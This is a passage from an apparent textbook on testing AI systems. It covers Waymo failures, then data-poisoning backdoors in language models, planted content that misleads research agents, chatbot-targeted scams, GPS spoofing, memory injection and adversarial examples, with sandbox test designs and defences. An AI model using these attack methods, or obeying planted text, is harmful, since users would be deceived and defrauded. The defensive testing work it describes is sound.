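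With ten factors, 16 tests cannot cover every pair of values, because they could do so only if no pair appeared twice. Each value of a factor would have to appear in four tests, so any one test would share its value for each factor with three others. Those three would have to be different tests for each factor, because a test that matched on two factors would repeat a pair. Ten factors would therefore require 30 other tests, but there are only 15. In practice, software that builds pairwise tests needs a few dozen.

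Pairwise tests can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The ten factors have 7,680 possible triples of values, and each test covers 120, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, or 47%. Covering every triple would take at least 64 tests, and in practice more. A sensible compromise is to cover all pairs and then add the most dangerous triples by hand.

The method also can't find a factor that nobody listed. A list that describes the road around one car would leave out the number of other cars requesting help at the same moment. It is also easy to omit timing, such as whether a police officer disappears behind a van before or after the car stops. Testers can add these factors once a hazard analysis or an incident reveals them.

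### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis. The designers had planned for dark traffic lights by having the cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

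But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that many cars stopped at intersections and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

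Waymo's account omits the number of stalled cars and how long they waited, so we cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the power cut had also disrupted the mobile phone network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility and two others: the cars' software may have rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the last explanation but does not rule out the others.

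Smith also noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might have required moving another first, which a test with a single car would not have shown.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. A single dark traffic signal is routine, and Waymo had a rule for it, but Waymo had not planned for the number of cars that would need help at once.

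Planning from an average can hide this problem. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, about ten cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it at once less than 0.2% of the time, so a team that can help 20 cars at once looks large enough. But if the problems all have the same cause, the average is still ten, yet no car might need help 99% of the time and all 1,000 might need it in the remaining 1%.

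Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer requests for human checks would shorten the queue, but the cars would also make more decisions on their own. Testers should therefore measure errors at intersections as well as waiting time. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, suggested that the company hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

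### Overload at the flood desk

Human checks at the flood desk could fail in the same way. Suppose its language model refers doubtful reports to five analysts, who each clear 12 an hour. Together they can clear 60 an hour. In a severe storm, 200 arrive every hour, so the analysts fall behind by 140 an hour:

backlog after t hours = (200 − 5 × 12) × t = 140t

After three hours, 420 reports are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, a report that arrives then will wait 420/60 = 7 hours. The desk's operating conditions exclude reports more than six hours old, so this one will be too old before anyone checks it. Even if referrals then drop to 20 an hour, clearing the backlog will take 420/(60 − 20) = 10.5 hours.

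A test on an ordinary day would give little warning of this. If reports arrive at random and checking times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one minute at 40 referrals an hour and about ten minutes at 55. Above 60 an hour, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

Keeping up with 200 referrals an hour would take 17 analysts. It may be cheaper to group reports about the same street and move reports of trapped people to the front. The desk also needs a rule for reports that nobody has checked. The briefing could list them separately as unconfirmed, because the language model's worst failure is to omit a true report of flooding.

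A car waiting for an answer needs a similar rule. Waymo's cars are meant to be "Level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that drives itself within set conditions and can stop safely without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may be only Level 3.

The agency could test the desk's fallback with a drill that sends the analysts 200 referrals an hour for three hours. The agency should mix in reports it knows are true or false, to see whether tired analysts keep up by checking less carefully. It should then repeat the drill with the internet connection cut.

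### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped, but in autumn 2025 some drove on too early. Two parts of the software combined to cause the fault. An older feature kept the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. According to the NHTSA filing, the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

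| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's driverless fleet has the August software |
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on every affected car |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
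| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The December recall was a formal notice, since the cars already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, but Michigan Public (2025) reported on a letter from the Austin school district that described a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo said it had found a software issue and believed its updates would fix it.

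Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January and said they had continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes one of them in detail in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January and was the first vehicle to stop.

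The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus. In January, the car stopped correctly but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, so replaying the September incidents would not have tested for this failure. Testers need to show remote workers scenes with known answers, including buses seen at an angle or in poor light, and count how often the workers wrongly tell the car to proceed.

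Requiring a second worker to agree could help. If each worker is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because both workers see the same video. Asking two people about every case would also double the number of requests, which could worsen the backlog during a power cut.

### The federal query

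On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix on 17 November 2025. It also reports that local schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes Waymo as saying that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March.

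A query does not establish that the fix failed. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. A fair comparison would count incidents per stopped school bus the cars encountered, since the fleet has grown and schools close for the summer.

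Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a lack of citations doesn't prove that there were no violations. The first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. On the public evidence, the fix did not end the incidents, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell how much it reduced them.

### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered closed motorway lanes, in different ways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes from the next lane by driving between the cones. In some cases the software had given too much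 priority to avoiding other hazards, and in others it had not recognised the construction zone.

Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. The cars began returning to motorways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. That same week, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another motorway. California banned Waymo from its motorways starting 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite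 the corrections made after May.

Waymo then stopped motorway driving across the United States and issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. As of late November, it was still working on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Keeping the cars off motorways narrows their operating conditions. Waymo did something similar after 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo temporarily used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such limits work quickly, but only when someone can identify the danger in advance. Weather forecasts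 make that possible for flooding, but no map will show where the police are about to slow traffic.

### Retesting after a fix

To check a fix, testers should first reproduce the failure with the old software, then run the same test on the new version. If the old software passes, the test does not include whatever caused the failure.

They then need fresh variants, preferably written by someone who did not work on the fix. For a closed lane, a car might arrive by a ramp, through a gap in the cones or behind a police vehicle. Wind might have knocked some cones over, or a lorry might hide the sign. Testers can give the developers half of the variants and keep the rest secret. If the new software passes 19 of the 20 known variants but only 12 of the 20 secret ones, the developers have probably fixed the examples rather than the underlying fault.

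The team should also rerun its old tests, including those for unchanged features. The school-bus fault appeared when a new prediction method changed the effect of an existing feature. Because these failures are rare, a month without one after the update is weak evidence that the fix has worked.

A failure in one situation can suggest tests for others. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. It would be worth testing what the car does when other signals disappear from view while they still apply, such as school-bus stop arms, crossing guards and temporary stop signs. The flood desk could run a similar test with an evacuation notice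 that disappears from a council's web page while the order is still in force.

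## Testing for false data planted during collection

A false evacuation notice is as easy to publish as a real one. To mislead an AI system, an attacker often doesn't need to break into it, only to put false data where the system will collect them. The four main entry points differ in how soon the false data take effect and how hard they are to remove:

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | How to remove it |
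|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents that developers later collect | After the next training run | Retrain or replace the model |
| Retrieved pages | A web page, or a comment on one | When a search returns the page | Delete the page and every cached copy |
| Sensor feeds | The signal or the reading | At once | Restore the signal and correct the archive |
| An agent's memory | A note that the agent saves | In later tasks, perhaps weeks afterwards | Find and delete the note |

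Planted text can also contain hidden instructions, but a plausible falsehood is often enough.

### Backdoors in training data

Language models learn from text on the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens (words or parts of words) to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the attack seemed to become impractical as models grew.

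Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

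Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the trained model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so random words score far higher than ordinary sentences. Text was noticeably garbled once perplexity rose by 50.

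The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a partly trained open model switch from English to German. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor gradually weakened, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three comparisons and did not draw a general rule from them.

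The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An organisation that trains a small model on its own users' messages therefore can't rely on a large volume of honest messages to dilute a few false ones.

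### Limits of the 250-document result

The leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same experiment at their scale. The flat trend across a twentyfold range of model sizes is still a good reason to take the threat to them seriously.

The experiments also stopped before the safety training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. That training might remove a backdoor planted earlier, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive. They also note that writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Teaching an agent to take a harmful action in one particular situation might need many more documents.

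The figure of 250 is also a poor guide to propaganda, because a trigger phrase can be so rare that no other document in the training data contradicts what the model learns about it. But if the planted text is a false claim about a war, everything else in the training data about that war may contradict it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's success rate from "clean performance", the model's performance on unpoisoned data. A competent attacker tries to keep clean performance unchanged. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

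Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possibilities, so a million guesses would cover one in a million of them. Close guesses don't help either. The language-switching model kept writing English when the researchers replaced the trigger with a similar-looking phrase.

Some triggers do occur in normal use. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks triggered by a topic or writing style, and others in which the attacker doesn't alter the input at all. For example, someone might train a briefing model to play down floods in one district, so that any report from that district is a trigger. Testers can look for this by giving the model reports that differ only in the district's name. If it calls a metre of water "severe" in 11 districts and "minor" in the twelfth, they should investigate, though an unintended bias in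 the training data could have the same effect.

### The audit calculation

Suppose the 260 billion tokens used for Souly's largest model came from 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, an auditor who reads n documents at random has this chance of meeting at least one:

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

An auditor who reads 100,000 documents has about a 9% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million, which at a minute each is roughly 30 years of work for one person. These figures assume the auditor recognises every poisoned document on sight. An auditor who recognises only half of them would have to read about 6.2 million for the same 95% chance.

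Random audits work much better on small datasets. If 250 of 20,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. If only 20 are poisoned, the chance falls to 26%.

For large datasets, software has to do most of the searching. It can flag gibberish, near-identical documents, or an odd phrase that appears in hundreds of documents from new websites. To test the software, testers can add 50 marked examples of one kind of false data to a copy of the dataset and count how many it flags. If it flags 45, it catches about 90% of that kind. The result does not apply to other kinds, since a filter that catches gibberish may miss false claims that are well written.

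Organisations that download a ready-trained model usually can't audit its training data. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from "model poisoning", in which the attacker controls the training process and hands over a compromised model. Clean data don't protect against model poisoning, so organisations also need to know who trained the model and whether the downloaded file is the one its trainer released.

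### Planted comments and research agents

Search lets an attacker influence answers without waiting for anyone to train a model. A deep-research agent turns a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. These searches often return the same pages, so running many of them gives limited protection against any one bad page.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. Within a topic, the same pages kept coming up for differently worded questions, and one page came up for 16 questions, so an attacker who comments on such a page doesn't need to predict what anyone will ask.

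For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. They edited the short extract that the search engine returned for that page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. In a restaurant test, one agent then described a non-existent Mexican restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended".

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
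|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented item, if the agent retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Report named the invented item, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The study's headline range of 38–51% comes from the middle row, which excludes runs in which the agent never saw the planted text. The bottom row is the product of the first two, so for Co-STORM it is 0.61 × 0.51 = 0.31. Testers should report all three figures because the remedies differ. Choosing sources better lowers the first figure, and using those sources more carefully lowers the second.

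Altering three pages raised the overall rate to 33–46%. In another version, the agents received whole Reddit discussions, up to three of which ended with about 130 planted words. The planted words made up 0.5–4% of the text retrieved, yet the invented item appeared in 18–31% of all reports.

The agents also seemed more likely to repeat a plausible falsehood than an implausible one. When they retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. A tester who plants an implausible claim may therefore overestimate a system's safety.

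After an early version of the study was publicized, moderators of an online forum about medical supplements said people were already attempting this kind of manipulation there. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. It retrieved the planted text for 99 of them and named a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10%. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so fewer led to the altered page.

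All three agents used GPT-4o mini, the older model that came last of six in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, so these rates may not apply to current products. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because doing so would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web, but they did count the pages those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research. A low share suggests less exposure but doesn't prove it, since an agent can use a page without citing it.

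### Scams and propaganda aimed at chatbots

Real campaigns use the same method. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three security researchers found fake customer-service numbers for 374 brands, including major airlines and banks. Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that charged far more than the official rates. The scammers published thousands of posts a day on social networks and on government and university websites. AI systems continued to get the numbers from cached copies of deleted posts.

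Google told the researchers that its vulnerability reporting programme did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary between queries. That variation is a reason to repeat a test and count the failures, rather than to dismiss a recorded failure.

The 374 brands are targets, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give out fake numbers. In a November 2026 study that comes closer to measuring such a rate for shopping, the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Some of these sites may have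 been built to fool human shoppers and reached the chatbots by accident.

Governments have also tried to influence chatbots. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that a website posing as an American research institute published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days. Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026) identifies the site as the Hanover Institute and says it used technology designed to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

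The number of reports measures only the effort behind the campaign. To measure its effect, a tester would ask a chatbot the same questions with and without the site in its search results. In Huo's tests the same month, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, which is a reason not to assume that such campaigns succeed.

The Columbia Journalism Review column also warns that planted text can end up in training data, where its source is lost. This is a real risk, but a chatbot that reads a page to answer a question does not learn from it permanently unless the developer later trains on that page or on the conversation. Testers can check for the problem by repeating the questions with search switched off. If the chatbot still repeats the false claim, the claim came from the model itself or from its stored memory.

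A source's impressive appearance is weak evidence that it is honest. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to create a research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. The operation's posts reached few people, but a system that raised a source's trust score for named experts and a long list of publications might have ranked the institute highly.

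### Planting harmless falsehoods in a sandbox

Testers can measure a system's exposure to false data by planting a falsehood themselves in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system that can't affect the outside world. Zhang and colleagues' software intercepted each agent's search results and added the false text before passing them on. The text could affect an agent only if the agent's own search had found the page being altered, and the live web did not change.

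The false text should contain a marker, such as the name of a street that does not exist. Testers run each question with and without the planted text and record whether the system retrieved it, cited it, repeated it and changed its recommendation because of it. If the marker appears in a run without the planted text, either the sandbox is not isolating that text or the system's memory still holds something from a previous test.

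The position of the planted text also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues put theirs at the end of each page, where an agent that reads only part of a long page is most likely to miss it. A real attacker would try to get a comment to the top, so testers should try both positions. They also need to keep test results out of the real system's archive, because the system could later use a test briefing about an imaginary flood as a source.

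### Removing one source at a time

Testers can plant falsehoods to learn what an attacker could do. To find out how much a particular answer depends on each source, they can remove the sources one at a time and rerun the question.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so testers need to run each version of the source set several times. Suppose a briefing names a flooded street in nine of ten runs when the model has all the sources, but in only two of ten when one forum post is removed. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so the claim probably depends on that post. Removing each of 12 sources in turn, with ten runs for each reduced set and ten for the full set, takes 130 runs. To save time, testers can remove half the sources at once and investigate further only if the conclusion changes.

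Removing one source at a time misses copied claims. If three websites repeat the same rumour, removing any one of them does not change the result. Testers should group pages that share an origin, such as the same press release or news agency story, and remove each group as a whole.

A conclusion that rests on one source may still be true. For example, the first resident to report water in a street will be the only source for a while. The test identifies claims that someone should check, but it cannot show which ones are false.

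### Spoofed signals and false readings

An attacker can also falsify what a sensor measures. In 2013, Todd Humphreys and students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its captain's agreement. They broadcast faint imitation GPS signals from the upper deck towards the ship's antennas and slowly made them stronger than the real ones. The navigation system raised no alarm. When it showed the yacht drifting off course, the crew corrected the heading. This took the yacht off its true course and left a curved wake, although the electronic chart showed a straight line.

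The yacht's navigation did not depend on an AI model, but a model that took the yacht's position from the same equipment would have received the same false coordinates. Encrypting the connection between the receiver and the model would not have helped, because the data were already false when they reached the receiver.

Testers can imitate such attacks by replaying recorded data with changes. They might freeze a reading, make it jump, shift several neighbouring sensors together, or move one very slowly. Slow changes are a good test of alarms that check only the latest change. If an alarm sounds when a river gauge changes by more than 10 centimetres in 15 minutes, an attacker who lowers the reading by one more centimetre every 15 minutes can hide 40 centimetres of water in ten hours. Checking the total change over a day would be more likely to reveal this.

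Testers should feed false values into a copy of the system or run the test in a shielded room. Broadcasting false satellite signals in the open can endanger ships and aircraft, and many countries prohibit it.

The best cross-check uses a different physical measurement. A ship's crew can compare GPS with radar or a compass, and a flood agency can compare river gauges with rainfall and cameras. An attacker then has to falsify both kinds of signal so that they agree. Such checks also raise false alarms. Forty gauges reporting every 15 minutes produce 3,840 readings a day, so a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of them will interrupt staff about four times a day.

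### False memories

Many agents save notes about their users and past tasks. If a note is false, the agent may use it long after the original page is gone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from Forcepoint's X-Labs, a security research group. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains invisible text naming a fake company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company.

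MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, required no access to the memory store. The attacker only sent the agent ordinary-looking queries. An attacker can harm other people this way only by sharing a memory with them, as colleagues using one office assistant might. With three models, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack then worked more than 70% of the time. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, which points out that the MINJA researchers obtained these rates under idealised conditions. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all now old.

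A memory test needs at least two sessions. In the first, the agent reads a page containing a marked falsehood while doing an unrelated task. Testers then close the conversation, remove the page and check what the agent has saved. In a later session, they ask a question related to the falsehood. A second copy of the agent, which never read the page, answers the same question. If only the first copy repeats the falsehood, it probably came from memory.

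Testers should then delete the saved note and ask again, because the falsehood may survive in a summary the agent wrote from the note or in a document it produced for someone else. They should also repeat the test after filling the memory with a few hundred genuine notes. An agent with only one relevant note will almost certainly retrieve it, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in normal use.

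Forcepoint proposes saving each memory with its source, a risk score, and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The score rises if the text is meant to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar company. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user decides. Payment details and security contacts get extra scrutiny whatever their source.

These checks require the user's attention. If an assistant saves 20 notes a day and asks about every one, the user will get used to clicking "yes". Asking only about contradictions and payment details would mean fewer questions, but the assistant wouldn't ask about false notes on other new subjects, because they don't contradict anything it has saved. Testers should measure how many false notes users approve as well as how many the software flags.

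### US and allied guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) from New Zealand's NCSC, the guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, especially with sensitive or mission-critical data. It is not legally binding.

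*NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarises the guidance's three areas of risk and ten recommendations. The risks are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data that drift away from what the model learned. The recommendations include recording where data came from, checking that nobody has altered them, digitally signing approved changes, restricting access, and repeating the risk assessment regularly.

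CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* covers two attacks on large web datasets from the agencies' guidance. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy an address whose registration has expired and put different content there. An attacker can also edit a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving other editors no time to undo the change.

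The guidance came out before the 250-document experiments and the study of research agents. It is most useful for data that an organisation stores, because storage controls can't keep false information off a live web page. An agency whose system searches the web also needs rules about which sources can support a conclusion.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it helps with | What it misses | Main cost |
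|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Tracing a falsehood to its source and finding everything that used it | Lies from a correctly recorded source | Staff time; useful data of unknown origin |
| Fixed snapshot | Changes made after collection | Falsehoods already in the snapshot | Out-of-date information |
| Independent corroboration | A false report from one source | Coordinated reports that look independent | Delay; true reports that nobody else has made |
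| Limit on any one source | One website publishing hundreds of documents | An attacker with many websites | Detail from good sources |

A provenance record should include the source, the time of collection and every later change. Testers can check the record by declaring one source false and asking the team to find every dataset, briefing and saved memory that used it. If the team can't do this in a drill, it won't be able to remove the false data after a real attack.

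Engineers detect changes to a snapshot by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true. For lists of web addresses, requiring a matching hash also rejects legitimate pages where only a date or an advertisement has changed. Snapshots suit training data better than emergency reports, because a road can flood minutes after the snapshot.

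Corroboration is weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. But if the second source copies the first in 40% of cases and is independent in the rest, both are wrong 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 2.15% of the time, almost nine times as often.

A limit on the number of documents from each website is simple to set, but an attacker can easily get around it by using more websites. With a limit of 50, planting 250 documents takes five websites. Limiting each source's share of the retrieved text would also do little, because the planted words in Zhang and colleagues' tests made up 4% or less of the text and still reached the reports. It is more useful to limit what the system can conclude, for example by requiring sources with separate origins before it recommends an action.

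Zhang and colleagues also tested automatic defences. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack through those sites but reduced Co-STORM's average number of sources from 12.5 to 10.2. An AI grader's quality score barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers warn that this score is not very sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. A flood desk that blocked residents' posts could lose the earliest reports of a flood.

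Filtering out improbable text did not work, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum comments. Such a filter would have removed more honest comments than false ones. Screening every retrieved page with a language model would increase model calls by 33–61%. Screening only user-written pages would increase them by 7–11%, but would leave false reports on other sites unchecked.

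The researchers also compared poisoned reports with clean ones and found them hard to tell apart. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. This comparison favours the attacker, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between clean reports on the same question. Even so, one false recommendation changes very little of a long report, so checking overall similarity is unlikely to detect it. Checking where each recommendation came from is more likely to expose it.

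## Testing against inputs built to mislead the model

A model trained on sound data can still fail on an input designed to mislead it. An attacker might slightly alter an image or sensor readings so that a predictive model misreads them, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will summarise. Testers have to search for such inputs as an attacker would, because ordinary test data rarely contain them. They should also be wary of good results, because many defences stop every attack in a published collection but fail against an attacker who has studied the defence.

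### Small changes that add up

To a model, an image is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. To build an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a change δ to this list that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

As in the formula for worst-case error, f is the model, x is the original input, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. The limit ε is the most the attacker may change any one number in x. If ε is small enough, a person will see no difference in the image.

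Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every number that has a positive weight by ε and raises every number that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

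ε × average size of the weights × number of inputs

Suppose a flood model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with weights of average size 0.5, and the model converts that score to a probability with the standard logistic formula. An attacker who shifts each input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. This can move the score from 2 to −3, which cuts the predicted chance of a flood from 88% to 5%.

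Random errors of the same size change the score much less, because they mostly cancel out. If there are 1,000 inputs, every weight has size 0.5, and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Adding random noise to the test data is therefore a poor substitute for testing with an attack.

Training on noisy data is a poor defence against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of the errors. Networks trained on noisy digits still got 86–90% wrong, while a network trained on adversarial examples got 17.9% wrong.

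A neural network is not linear, so the attacker uses its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each input number changed slightly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on real networks. The networks responded less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The calculation above shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

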